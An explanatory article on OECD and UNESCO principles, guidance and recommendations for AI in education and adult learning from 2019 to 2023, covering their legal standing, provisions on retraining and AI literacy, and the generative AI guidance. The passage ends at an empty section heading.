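# OECD and UNESCO frameworks for AI in education and lifelong learning

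## The OECD, UNESCO and adult learning

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) are Paris-based intergovernmental bodies that advise governments on education and other subjects. Since 2019, each has issued principles, guidance and research reports on artificial intelligence in education, along with competency frameworks, structured lists of what people should know and be able to do. None of these documents is legally binding. A ministry may adapt one for its own schools, mention it in a strategy, or ignore it. Much of the material concerns children and students, but some concerns adults, most of whom have no school or teacher to teach them about AI and when to use it.

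### Two organisations with different starting points

The OECD dates from 1961 and had 38 member states in 2024. According to study notes from Ask Maeve, the OECD generally expects members to be advanced or emerging industrial countries with free markets and transparent governments. People know it mainly for economics. Salzman observed in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* that even those familiar with the organisation rarely think of its role in social or environmental matters.

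The OECD's interest in adult learning follows from that background. *Adult learning*, a web page on its policy work, argues that how far people, firms and economies gain from changes in the world of work depends on whether adults keep their skills relevant. Much of the argument rests on comparisons between countries. For example, low-skilled adults' participation in training is over 30 percentage points lower than that of other adults on average across OECD countries, and in some countries the gap exceeds 40. A poor result gives a government a reason to act even without a treaty obligation. Many of the OECD's comparisons come from its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), an international test of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving.

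UNESCO is part of the United Nations system, and every UN member has the right to join. It has more than 190 members, including many countries where the first problem in adult education is still teaching people to read. Its constitution, reprinted in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), dates from November 1945. In it, the founding states gave peace and human dignity as their reasons for creating the organisation and declared their belief in "full and equal opportunities for education for all". They also barred it from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a national curriculum is clearly such a matter.

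Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, restated this outlook in her foreword to the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning's *4th Global Report on Adult Learning and Education* (2019), calling education a fundamental human right and "a precious public good". A public good in this sense is something a society owes to all its members and benefits from as a whole, whether or not an employer would pay for it.

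The OECD's and UNESCO's views of adult learning overlap. The same global report lists gains for employers and the wider economy among the benefits of adult education, and the OECD urges governments to recognise what people without qualifications have learned informally. The two organisations differ more clearly over cases such as a literacy class for retired people that raises nobody's wages. Such a class can be a complete success by UNESCO's standards, but it is much harder to justify with an argument that starts from skills and productivity.

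### What governments take on

The organisations' documents look alike on a website, with the same logos and much the same vocabulary, but their standing varies a good deal.

| Document | Who adopts it | What a state undertakes | Reporting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Council recommendation | The OECD Council, where the members sit | A political commitment to do its best to implement the text | Set by each text, usually as a committee's report to the Council |
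| UNESCO recommendation | The General Conference of all member states | To put the text before its competent authorities and report; implementation is voluntary | National reports to the General Conference |
| Ministerial declaration | The states listed as adhering to it | Public support for shared principles or goals | None unless the states agree on some |
| Secretariat guidance | Nobody; the organisation's staff publish it | Nothing | None |
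| Research report | Nobody; its authors answer for it | Nothing | None |

In its account of its legal instruments, the OECD distinguishes the Council's Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, from its Recommendations, which create no legal obligation. The difference is smaller in practice. Instituto Talanoa, a Brazilian policy institute, pointed out in *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) that the OECD has no sanctions for breaches of either kind, and relies on peer pressure and published comparisons. States that adhere to a recommendation have also often helped to write it. According to *Raising the bar*, the OECD's brochure on its standards, members request a standard, expert committees lead the negotiation, and governments agree the result by consensus.

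UNESCO adopts recommendations through a slower and more formal process. Under the rules in its 1996 manual, the secretariat prepares a preliminary study, which the Executive Board, a smaller body of elected member states, examines. The General Conference, in which each member has one vote, then decides whether the question needs an international standard and whether that standard should be a convention or a recommendation. It cannot vote on a text until its next ordinary session, normally two years later, and governments comment on drafts in the meantime. A convention requires a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation requires only a simple majority. UNESCO's *Preliminary Study of the Technical and Legal Aspects* (2024) belongs to the first stage of this process. In it, the Director-General raised the question of revising the 1966 and 1997 recommendations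 on the status of teachers.

After a vote in favour, every member state must submit the recommendation to its competent authorities, meaning whichever ministry or legislature has power over the subject, within a year of the session's close. The 1996 rules also require each state to report on the action it has taken. Both duties come with membership, so they apply even to states that voted against the text, but neither requires a state to implement the recommendation. Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide from an advocacy group, describes a stronger obligation, under which states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. It adds that a UNESCO committee monitors implementation and examines complaints about education, though even on that reading a negligent government faces nothing worse than embarrassment.

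The OECD classes ministerial declarations as "substantive outcome documents", which the listed states adopt individually at a ministerial or other high-level meeting, and which usually contain general principles or long-term goals. UNESCO's world conferences on adult education produce similar documents. At the sixth, held in Belém, Brazil, in 2009, 144 states adopted the Belém Framework for Action and agreed to regular monitoring. The seventh, in 2022, produced its successor, the Marrakech Framework for Action.

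No government has agreed to the contents of guidance and research reports. The UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning, a Hamburg institute within UNESCO that specialises in adult education, takes sole responsibility for its publications, and its 2019 global report carries a notice that UNESCO is not responsible for the contents. A newspaper line such as "UNESCO tells countries to regulate AI in classrooms" could therefore refer to a text that 190 governments voted on or to one that a few specialists wrote with outside experts. Guidance is not evidence of what governments have promised, but a ministry may still find it more useful than a diplomatic text because it can go into more detail.

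### Adult learning and education

UNESCO's member states defined adult learning in the Recommendation on Adult Learning and Education, adopted on 13 November 2015 to replace a 1976 text. According to UNESCO's *Revision of the Recommendation on the Development of Adult Education* (2015), a world conference asked for an update in 1997 and another repeated the request in 2009. Experts met in 2012, the General Conference approved the revision in 2013, and 47 member states commented on the first draft in 2014. Even counted from 2012, the process took three years, which is too slow for a technology that changes within months. That is probably one reason why UNESCO has handled so much of AI in education through staff guidance.

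UNESCO defines adult learning and education as "the entire body of learning processes, formal, non-formal and informal" through which adults develop their capabilities for living and working. Formal learning leads to a recognised qualification, such as a diploma. Non-formal learning is organised and planned but usually doesn't lead to a qualification, as with an evening class at a library. Informal learning is what people pick up at work, at home or from one another. The definition sets no age limit. It covers anyone whose society regards them as an adult, as well as people below the legal age of majority who take part in adult education, such as a 16-year-old who left school early and joins a literacy course.

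The Recommendation covers three fields of learning:

- literacy and basic skills, including the ability to solve problems in a technological environment
- continuing training and professional development
- education for active citizenship, which different countries call community, popular or liberal education

Job training falls almost entirely in the field of continuing training, so "adult learning" and "job training" are not interchangeable. In its 2015 paper on the revision, UNESCO explained that adult learning "deliberately includes but goes beyond skills development and enhancing employability". For example, a course that helps a pensioner recognise a cloned voice on the telephone is adult learning, though a labour ministry would not count it as training.

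Lifelong learning covers learning at every age, from nursery school onwards, and in every setting, with adult learning as one part. The difference matters when reading policy documents, because a government can announce a lifelong learning strategy and spend nearly all of the money on schools.

Vocational education and training (VET), which prepares people for particular occupations, partly overlaps with adult learning. A 45-year-old electrician who takes a course on solar panels is in both vocational and adult education, while a 16-year-old apprentice electrician in upper secondary school is usually only in vocational education. UNESCO's members revised a separate recommendation on vocational education at the same session in 2015. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, noted in *UNESCO adopts international standards to promote adult and vocational education* (2015) that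 the vocational recommendation contained no specific funding commitments.

The adult learning text has the same weakness. Under it, governments should "mobilize and allocate sufficient financial resources", but it sets no figure. Literacy teaching should be free, and governments may also consider individual learning accounts, which give each person a sum to spend on courses. Phrases such as "should consider" and "according to their specific conditions" recur throughout and give finance ministries wide discretion. Some years later, the summary of UNESCO's fifth global report on adult learning reported that nearly half of all countries spent 2% or less of their education budgets on adult learning.

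Monitoring relies on governments' reports about themselves. For the 2019 global report, the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning received national reports from 159 countries, a response rate of 80%, up from 71% in the previous round. That is high for a survey with no penalty for not responding. The reports provide good evidence of what ministries believe, or wish to report, about their own systems, but much weaker evidence of what adults have learned.

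### Teaching with AI, teaching about AI, and retraining

Writing on AI and education often fails to distinguish three activities. The first is using AI to teach, such as a chatbot that explains fractions or software that translates a course for recent immigrants. The second is teaching people about AI so that they can use it, judge its output and make decisions about it, an ability usually called AI literacy. The third is retraining people whose work AI changes, and the new skills may have nothing to do with AI. For example, a translator who loses clients to AI software might retrain as a nurse and never study AI.

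UNESCO's 2015 Recommendation predates today's AI, but it covers equivalent matters in separate paragraphs. It presents information technology as a means of access that could especially help people with disabilities and allow learning "anytime and anywhere". It includes problem solving in a technological environment under literacy, and changing work under continuing training. Its objectives for adult learning as a whole include enabling adults to shape developments in the economy as well as deal with them, an aim that purely economic accounts tend to omit.

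These activities should be kept separate because success means something different in each. Researchers can test an AI tutor by comparing what people learn with and without it. A course in AI literacy needs a test of understanding or judgement, such as whether participants notice when an AI confidently gives a false answer. Retraining has to improve later employment and earnings, which may take years and depends on whether employers are hiring. A good result for the tutor is therefore no evidence that the other two work. Education ministries also tend to be responsible for teaching and labour ministries for retraining, and under the Recommendation governments should consider forums that bring such ministries together.

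One course can involve all of this. A bookkeeper whose firm has automated its invoices might enrol in a public programme, practise with a chatbot, and learn to check accounting software for errors. A government could report the programme under any of the headings, but the evidence for its effects depends on what was measured.

### Tracing a framework's influence on national policy

International organisations often cite countries that have "taken up" their frameworks. The phrase can describe three quite different relationships between a country and a framework, and each needs its own evidence.

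Adaptation means that a government has rewritten a framework for its own system. Showing this requires either a national document that acknowledges the original or a ministry's statement that it worked from the original. It also requires visible reworking, such as keeping the same areas or levels but adding local examples and legal duties. UNESCO generally hopes for this kind of use. In the draft Recommendation it circulated in April 2015, UNESCO warned that international cooperation should not merely transfer curricula and methods from elsewhere.

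Citation is a weaker link. A national strategy may name a framework as a source, perhaps in a footnote. This is evidence that officials knew of the document and thought it worth mentioning, but not that it changed the policy.

Parallel policy means that a government has done something similar to what a framework recommends, with no documented link between the two. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence. A policy that came before the framework cannot derive from it, but a later policy may not derive from it either, since two governments facing the same chatbots in the same year may reach the same rules independently. A government's policy may even have influenced the framework, because OECD members negotiate the organisation's recommendations themselves and tend to draw on their existing policies.

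Some evidence does not fit neatly into these categories. *Digital empowerment for lifelong learning and transformative andragogy (DELTA) for adult educators* (2025), from the UNESCO Institute for Lifelong Learning and Shanghai Open University, sets out digital skills for people who teach adults. Working groups from eight countries, including Kenya, Nepal and China, reviewed the draft and suggested ways to fit it to national settings. They helped write the framework, but this counts as adaptation only if one of those governments issues its own version. Survey answers need similar care. For its 2019 report, the Institute counted countries that said their legislation reflected the essential points of the 2015 Recommendation. A researcher can use such an answer to find the relevant statute, but must read the statute to establish whether the link exists.

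## The first principles on AI and education, 2019 to 2021

The OECD and UNESCO issued their first principles on AI in May 2019. A UNESCO conference in Beijing ended on 18 May with an agreed document on AI in education, and OECD ministers adopted more general principles four days later. In 2021 UNESCO added a guide for education ministries and a formal recommendation on the ethics of AI. All four texts cover adults, but as often in passages about jobs as in passages about education.

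### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding Council recommendation. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to help prepare the recommendation. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from it. By the end of 2023, the OECD's members and eight non-members, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to it.

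The first half of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence sets out five principles for everyone who builds, runs or is affected by AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The second half makes five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, human capacity and international cooperation. Neither half mentions schools or education. Recommendation 2.4, on "building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation", covers adults, mostly as workers.

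Under 2.4, governments should "empower people to effectively use and interact with AI systems", partly by giving them the necessary skills. This applies to retired people as much as to employees. The rest of 2.4 concerns work. Governments should take steps, partly through talks with employers and unions ("social dialogue"), towards a "fair transition" for workers. These steps include training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs to AI, and access to new openings. Governments should also promote responsible use of AI at work and aim for its benefits to be widely shared. On the day the principles were released, TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, welcomed them in *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*.

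The Council revised the principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI, and added passages on disinformation, misuse and ways to override unsafe systems. Recommendation 2.4 hardly changed. Support for displaced workers now explicitly includes social protection, such as unemployment benefit, and the aims of responsible AI use at work now include improving public services as well as jobs. Governments' commitments to adults on training and skills are the same as in 2019.

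The Council had also asked for a report on implementation within five years. In that report, the OECD (2024) relied mainly on a survey in which national contact points describe their governments' AI policies twice a year. By January 2024, its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the 46 adhering countries, 41 had a national AI strategy, and building human capacity was among policymakers' main priorities. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. For adult learning, the evidence shows only that governments have announced policies. The number of initiatives does not measure how many people took a course or whether it helped them. The OECD acknowledged that national monitoring and evaluation of AI strategies was "still rare".

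### The Beijing Consensus

UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) is much more directly about learning but has weaker formal standing. UNESCO and the Chinese government organised the conference that produced it. About 500 people from more than 100 countries took part, including some 50 ministers and vice-ministers, academics, companies and campaign groups. *Integration of AI with education advocated* (Zhang, 2019), a report for China Daily Global, says the participants passed it as a guiding document. They adopted it in their own name, without the drafting rounds and General Conference vote that a UNESCO recommendation requires.

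Twenty-five of the Consensus's 44 paragraphs list actions that governments and other stakeholders should "consider implementing" in line with their own laws and policies. On a strict reading, a government could consider all of these actions, reject them all, and still comply.

In the first of two paragraphs on lifelong learning, the participants called on governments to adopt AI platforms and learning analytics, the analysis of data about how people study, as "key technologies" for lifelong learning systems. The aim was personalised learning at any time and in any place, with respect for learners' choices. They also wanted AI to help people accumulate and transfer credit for what they had learned, which would matter to someone with long experience but no certificate.

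The second paragraph is about equipping older people, especially older women, with the values and skills needed for living with AI. It calls on governments to run "well-funded programmes" that allow older workers to remain economically active "for as long as they choose" and to take part in society. This aim is more generous than keeping people in work until the state pension age, because the worker decides when to stop.

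The Consensus also calls for AI literacy "across all layers of society" without neglecting reading and arithmetic, and for better ways to anticipate which skills the labour market will need. Participants asked governments to build lifelong learning systems around AI, but later noted a lack of systematic studies of AI's effects in education. They recommended more research, and advised pilot tests in schools but not for the adult learning platforms.

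The last six paragraphs are invitations to UNESCO's Director-General to take actions such as setting up an online clearing house for AI courses and policies, helping countries train teachers, and developing guidelines for policymakers.

### UNESCO's guidance for policy-makers

*AI and education* (Miao, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) set out the guidelines two years after the Beijing Consensus. It was written as part of the follow-up to Beijing and reprints many of the Consensus's paragraphs in boxes beside its own text. Fengchun Miao ran UNESCO's unit for technology and AI in education, and Wayne Holmes had been a researcher at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Their two co-authors worked at Beijing Normal University, and China's Weidong Group paid for the publication. Like other staff guidance, it does not commit UNESCO.

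Miao and colleagues described how AI works, its uses in education and its risks, then reviewed national policies and made recommendations, several of which concern adults. They recommended that institutions use AI to serve more "non-traditional learners" and to track qualifications that people earn in different places. They said governments should campaign against the barriers that keep older people from using AI, forecast changes in employment, and develop retraining for people whose jobs are at risk of automation, with special protection for older workers, who may find new skills harder to learn. They also recommended that all citizens receive a basic education in AI that covers its limits, its effects on daily life and ways to protect their privacy.

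The case for retraining rested on forecasts. Miao and colleagues cited an estimate that 30% of work activities could be automated by 2030, affecting up to 375 million workers, and noted that consultancies disagreed about how many jobs AI would remove and create. They offered Singapore's SkillsFuture programme and free online courses such as Finland's *Elements of AI* as promising examples, but reported no results for participants.

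Miao and colleagues were more sceptical about AI as a teaching tool. They found little robust evidence that commercial tutoring systems worked as well as their makers claimed, although some systems built by researchers had compared well with whole-class teaching. They advised ministries to weigh costs and risks first, run local pilots and check vendors' claims before buying at scale. This advice was much more cautious than the Beijing Consensus had been about lifelong learning platforms.

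### One retraining scheme, organised three ways

In their review, Miao and colleagues sorted national policies into three approaches to AI. An *independent* approach is a stand-alone AI policy or strategy. An *integrated* approach adds AI to an existing policy on education or digital technology. A *thematic* approach addresses one topic connected with AI and education, such as data protection.

A government might want to offer a year of part-time training for other work to each of 20,000 clerks who are likely to lose their jobs as firms automate their invoicing.

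Under an independent approach, retraining is part of the national AI strategy, and the office in charge of the strategy controls the funding. The United Arab Emirates' 2017 strategy takes this approach, with education as one of nine sectors. The office can act quickly and connect the scheme to forecasts of which jobs AI will change next. It may also end up focusing on training AI specialists, since that is usually the aim of AI strategies. South Korea's 2016 plan, another example, set a target of 5,000 new AI graduates a year, which would do little for a 52-year-old clerk who needs retraining.

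An integrated approach keeps the clerks in the ordinary adult training system and changes its rules. They become eligible for existing grants, and colleges open more places on courses that already lead to recognised qualifications. Argentina took a similar approach in schools in 2017, when its digital learning policy, *Aprender Conectados*, brought programming and robotics into compulsory education. This kind of retraining can outlast an AI strategy. But clerks must compete with everybody else for places, and a few years later it may be hard to tell how much help went to people displaced by AI.

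With a thematic approach, the government creates a separate measure for clerical workers displaced by automation, with its own budget and entry rules. This makes evaluation easier because the target group is clear. But the measure excludes borderline cases, such as a call-centre worker whose employer has switched to a chatbot, or a clerk who would rather learn to supervise the invoicing software than change occupation.

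The categories are loose, as Miao and colleagues said, and a country can use several at once, as China and the European Union both do in their table. Miao and colleagues did not compare results, and none of the policies in the table is a retraining scheme for adults, so a labour ministry can use the categories to see its options but not to learn which works best. For the clerks, an integrated scheme with a separate budget line would probably avoid the worst problems, since it would keep the recognised qualifications and still let the government trace the money.

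### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's most authoritative text of the period was its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In November 2019 the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a standard on AI ethics, and it adopted the result on 23 November 2021. The published version has 141 paragraphs. It sets out four values and ten principles, then applies them in eleven policy areas, including data, gender and health.

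One of the principles is awareness and literacy. Governments, companies, the media and others should educate the public so that everyone can make informed decisions about using AI and be protected from undue influence. Under the policy area on education and research, governments should provide "adequate AI literacy education to the public on all levels". They should first make sure that people have the skills AI literacy depends on, including reading, arithmetic and basic digital skills. Awareness programmes should be accessible to people without a technical background, and courses in AI ethics should be available in local and indigenous languages and in formats that disabled people can use.

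These paragraphs never mention adults specifically, though "the public" must include them. Their more detailed points about teaching are about classrooms. For example, AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities", and relations between teachers and students should remain central.

The policy area on the economy and labour is more explicit. Paragraph 118 calls for a fair transition for "at-risk employees", in language close to the OECD's, but UNESCO goes further. Governments should look for ways to keep people employed while they retrain, and explore "safety net" programmes for those who cannot be retrained, a group the other texts do not mention. They should also ensure enough public money for these measures and, if necessary, change their tax rules to counter unemployment caused by automation. One weakness is that "employees" excludes self-employed people, such as freelance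 illustrators and market traders, who may be just as exposed to AI and who make up a large share of adults in many of UNESCO's member states.

UNESCO offered governments two monitoring tools: a readiness assessment that shows how well prepared a country is, and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems. UNESCO later wrote that other international instruments lack such tools and that it was piloting its own. They may well help a ministry find gaps in its laws, but neither is designed to show whether displaced workers found new jobs.

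### Promises that a government could break

| Text | Who is to act | What it offers adults | How progress is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Adhering governments, working with employers, unions and others | Skills to use AI, training throughout working life, support after job loss | Governments describe their policies twice a year; a committee reports to the Council |
| UNESCO's Beijing Consensus | Governments and other stakeholders | AI literacy, flexible lifelong learning, funded programmes for older workers | No check on governments; advice to study AI's effects |
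| Guidance by Miao and colleagues | Education policymakers | Basic AI education, retraining for jobs at risk, protection for older workers | Ministries' own pilots and evaluations |
| UNESCO's ethics Recommendation | UNESCO member states | Public AI literacy, reskilling, a possible safety net | Self-monitoring with UNESCO's tools, plus the reports that membership requires |

Most of the provisions on adults are too vague for an outsider to examine a country a few years later and show that its government had not kept them. Under the OECD's wording, governments should "take steps" towards a fair transition, which a single course for forty people would satisfy. The Beijing Consensus refers to "well-funded" programmes and the ethics Recommendation to "sufficient public funding", but a finance ministry can describe almost any sum in those terms. The OECD did ask governments to support internationally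 comparable indicators, but these are meant to measure AI research, development and deployment, not training.

Some provisions are easier to test. A country where automation was eliminating jobs and which had no reskilling programme would clearly fall short of paragraph 118. A researcher could also easily check the provision on languages, for example by finding out whether a blind speaker of Quechua can take an online course in AI ethics. Even the Beijing participants' aim for older workers could be tested by asking recent retirees whether they had wanted to stop working, though nobody is required to ask them.

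The clearest obligations fall on the organisations themselves. An OECD committee had to report to the Council within five years of May 2019, and did so a month early. Its next report is due by May 2029. After that, the OECD requires one only every ten years, a long interval for a policy on AI. UNESCO's staff had a list of products to deliver after the Beijing conference, including the 2021 guidance.

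The vague wording is defensible, because a sum per worker that suited Norway would be meaningless in Niger, and governments would probably not have agreed on one. But the texts could have asked each country to choose and publish its own figure for adult training. Miao and colleagues came closest to this when they advised ministries to set measurable targets for inclusion, citing, among other examples, Finland's plan to train 1% of its population in AI. They did not suggest that other countries adopt a similar target.

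### AI in education before the chatbots

All of these texts predate the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and describe an earlier generation of AI products for education. Miao and colleagues described these products most fully. The most common were intelligent tutoring systems, of which they counted more than 60 on the market. These systems lead a student step by step through a structured subject such as mathematics, estimate what the student has understood, and adjust the difficulty and hints. Other software made predictions. For example, OU Analyse, at Britain's Open University, used student data to identify people at risk of failing so that tutors could step in. A third group handled administration, including admissions, timetables and attendance.

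Chatbots had a minor role. Most picked scripted replies by keyword and answered questions such as when an assignment was due. Tutoring systems that could hold a conversation existed mainly in research projects. Miao and colleagues imagined an AI companion that would help people decide what to learn throughout their lives. They thought it would not be especially hard to build on a smartphone, but wrote that there were no commercial products of this kind at the time and little research.

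The other documents share these assumptions. The Beijing Consensus calls for adaptive learning, data analysis and remote assessment. The ethics Recommendation applies its strict requirements for educational AI to systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and the Council added "content" to the list only in November 2023, to make clear that generative AI was included.

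Miao and colleagues warned that AI could already write essays in a student's own style, which teachers would probably struggle to detect. They also suggested that recent progress might be reaching a ceiling and that the field was "still waiting for the next big breakthrough". That judgement proved wrong, and UNESCO issued separate guidance on generative AI in 2023.

The safeguards in the older view of AI in education depend on an institution. A ministry runs a pilot, a college checks the vendor's claims, and teachers receive training before the software arrives. An adult enrolled at the college benefits from these safeguards, but someone who uses a free chatbot at home to learn bookkeeping does not, because no institution chose the tool and no teacher is present.

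The provisions that have lasted better concern what people know and are entitled to, regardless of the product they use. One is the duty to provide AI literacy to the public. Another is paragraph 127 of the ethics Recommendation, under which users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, refuse the interaction and ask for a human. It applies well to a person learning alone with a chatbot, but UNESCO placed it in the policy area on health and social well-being, where an official responsible for adult education could easily miss it.

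## Guidance on generative AI, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to Euronews' *First guide on AI in education recommends 13 years as minimum age* (2023). Before ChatGPT, an education ministry could usually decide whether AI entered its classrooms, because someone had to buy and install a tutoring system. Once students could open a chatbot at home without asking a teacher and hand in what it wrote, ministries lost much of their control over access, and homework essays became weaker evidence of what students could do.

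In *Generative AI and the future of education*, Stefania Giannini (2023), then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Education, wrote that in most countries a new textbook needed far more authorisations than an AI tool, and that many AI tools had needed none. Reviewers typically check schoolbooks for accuracy, age suitability, teaching method and cultural fit, which includes bias. Giannini wanted ministries to check AI tools in a similar way before schools used them widely, because companies would have a conflict of interest in judging their own products. One obstacle was a lack of expertise, as fewer than 1% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in government. A chatbot is also harder to check than a book, because its answers vary from user to user and its maker can change the model after approval.

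### The survey of May 2023

On 25 May 2023 UNESCO hosted an online meeting of more than 40 ministers on generative AI in education (allAfrica, 2023). Most governments were still working out a response. For the meeting, UNESCO had surveyed more than 450 schools and universities worldwide, and fewer than 10% had an institutional policy or formal guidance on generative AI.

DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023) notes that the respondents came from UNESCO's own networks, the Associated Schools and the University Chairs. The sample was therefore not random. Institutions that join such networks probably follow international debates more closely than most, so the share with formal guidance elsewhere may have been even lower. The question also did not cover informal rules, such as a teacher telling a class when it may use a chatbot.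 Since UNESCO surveyed only schools and universities, the result does not cover libraries, adult education centres or employers.

UNESCO later attributed the low figure of 10% largely to the absence of national regulations, but a count of policies cannot establish the cause. ChatGPT was only six months old, and many institutions may not have had time to write a policy. Later counts of universities found that policies were more common, so the 10% figure is best read as describing only the month in which it was collected.

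### UNESCO's seven steps for governments

UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* followed on 7 September 2023. It was the first global guidance on the subject and, like the 2021 guide for ministries, came from UNESCO's staff. Government Technology, an American magazine about the public sector, summarised the seven steps that it recommends to governments:

1. Adopt or develop general data protection law, with regular monitoring of generative AI systems.
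2. Revise and fund national AI strategies that cover every sector, including education.
3. Turn ethical principles for AI into enforceable laws or regulations.
4. Apply or update copyright law to cover AI-generated content.
5. Find the gaps in existing regulation and keep revising it as the technology develops.
6. Train teachers and researchers to use generative AI properly, and continue to coach them.
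7. Hold public debates on the long-term consequences for education and research.

An education ministry could carry out only the last two of the seven steps largely by itself. The others also required action by other ministries and parliament, which are usually responsible for data protection and copyright.

The guidance also warned that GPT models, the kind behind ChatGPT, might breach the European "right to be forgotten" because developers cannot remove a person's data from a model once they have trained it. It added that only the United States, China and parts of Europe had regular access to the technology and its training methods. Other countries risked depending on models that reflected the values of the global north.

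The guidance addresses regulators, providers, institutions and individual users, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, a 2025 survey of AI frameworks. Providers should answer for the lawful use of their products, respect intellectual property and prevent the spread of disinformation and hate speech, Arab News reported in *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023). Schools and universities should check that a tool is ethically acceptable and useful for teaching. *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, Beijing Normal University's summary of the document, adds that fluent output cannot replace educational judgement. It is reasonable to expect a large university to check tools in this way, but a village school or a small evening college would struggle to do so without help from a ministry.

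UNESCO also discussed uses such as helping to outline research, helping teachers plan courses and giving learners one-to-one language practice. It raised the prospect of "EdGPT", models trained on specialised data for education. It said people should not use generative AI where it would deprive learners of the chance to develop through observation, experiments, discussion with others and their own reasoning. It also said governments should include AI in the curricula of schools and vocational education.

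The call for teacher training later became more specific. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) describes UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for teachers, which sets out fifteen competencies at three levels.

### The age limit of 13

News reports mostly led with the age limit. UNESCO's press release, reprinted by the GCED Clearinghouse (2023), an online library on global citizenship education, said the guidance set an age limit of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom. The guidance itself was less definite. In it, UNESCO proposed an age limit for "independent conversations" with generative AI and asked countries to debate the threshold publicly. It noted that ChatGPT required users to be at least 13 and that some people wanted to raise the limit to 16.

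The two versions would lead to different rules. An 11-year-old who works through a chatbot's answers with a teacher would break an age limit of 13 for classroom use, but not an age limit for independent conversations.

The Washington Examiner article *UNESCO recommends age limit of 13 for classroom artificial intelligence use* links that limit to a 1998 American law on children's online privacy. Legislators chose the age for the websites of that time, long before anyone could study how a 13-year-old judges a chatbot's answers, so it has little to do with learning. In the later *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, the OECD asks policymakers for "age-appropriateness", according to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform that mentions no particular age.

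### Which provisions suit adults

A catalogue entry for UNESCO's guidance lists its education levels as primary, secondary and higher, but not adult education. Some of the guidance's provisions still apply well to adults.

The age limit does not affect adults, and the case for vetting every tool they use is weaker. Giannini argued for caution partly because children are much easier to manipulate than adults. A chatbot can mislead adults too, for instance with confident advice about a debt, but few people would want a ministry to decide which tools adults may use at home. Warnings and education suit adults better than requiring official approval for each tool. Vetting still makes sense where a college chooses a tool and requires its adult students to use it.

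UNESCO's advice on when to avoid AI depends on what someone is trying to learn, whatever their age. For example, a retired accountant can ask a chatbot to draft a letter of complaint without losing practice she needs, but a 40-year-old in a literacy class who has it write his exercises loses as much practice as a child would.

Privacy law, copyright rules and duties on providers protect adults wherever they study, and they matter most to people who learn alone. The general laws that UNESCO recommended would help these learners more than most of its advice about education, but would not help them notice when an AI's answer is wrong.

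### The OECD and the teachers' unions

The OECD's secretariat wrote its guidelines jointly with Education International, the federation of teachers' unions. They gave a first version to education ministers and union leaders at the 2023 International Summit of the Teaching Profession, then revised it after consulting countries and experts. The result, OECD's *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023), covers AI and digital technology in general, with generative AI as one part. It contains nine guidelines for education authorities:

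1. Provide affordable, high-quality internet access to all learners and teachers, in school and outside it. Poor connections are no reason to give up on technology, since some tools work offline part of the time.
2. Offer good digital learning materials for use at school and at home, and let teachers choose among them. Training in generative AI may help to prevent new gaps between confident and hesitant users.
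3. Make critical use of digital tools part of teachers' training throughout their careers, and let teachers decide what form that training takes.
4. Protect the wellbeing of students and teachers, partly by balancing digital and other activities.
5. Involve teachers and students in designing AI tools, with clear rules against using them to test unsuitable products.
6. Support research on which tools work and for whom, publish the results, and do not punish teachers when an experiment fails.
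7. Protect data, test tools for bias, and give schools guidance or ready-made contracts for commercial products. Employers should negotiate the use of data about teachers with their unions.
8. Explain the aims and workings of any tool that affects important decisions, such as an automated assessment, and negotiate its use with everyone concerned.
9. Give people timely human help when an automated system causes a problem and, where appropriate, a human alternative to the system.

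The guidelines were negotiated, and one of the parties represents teachers, which probably explains why they are so detailed about training, workload and bargaining. They acknowledge that many AI tools have not clearly improved learning or reduced teachers' work, and that research linking heavy device use to poorer results is inconclusive. They still recommend limiting screen time, partly so that children keep up other activities that people have long valued.

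Checking whether an admissions system treats one ethnic group unfairly requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive. The guidelines therefore recommend that authorities balance privacy against fairness, and acknowledge that people cannot always opt out of data collection.

Adults appear mainly as teachers. Vocational learners are mentioned only briefly, as people who could practise on simulators before entering a workplace. The guideline on human alternatives would still help many adult learners. It recommends that institutions which use AI to supervise remote exams also offer a human supervisor, because students' homes differ so much. For example, a nurse taking a certificate exam in a crowded flat would have good reason to want a human supervisor, because the software may mistake a passing relative for a helper.

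Negotiation is harder to arrange for adults. Schoolteachers have unions and pupils have parents, but people on a ten-week evening course rarely have anyone to represent them. Education International has continued to use the guidelines and later included them as an appendix to a publication on the teaching summits.

### What governments had done by early 2024

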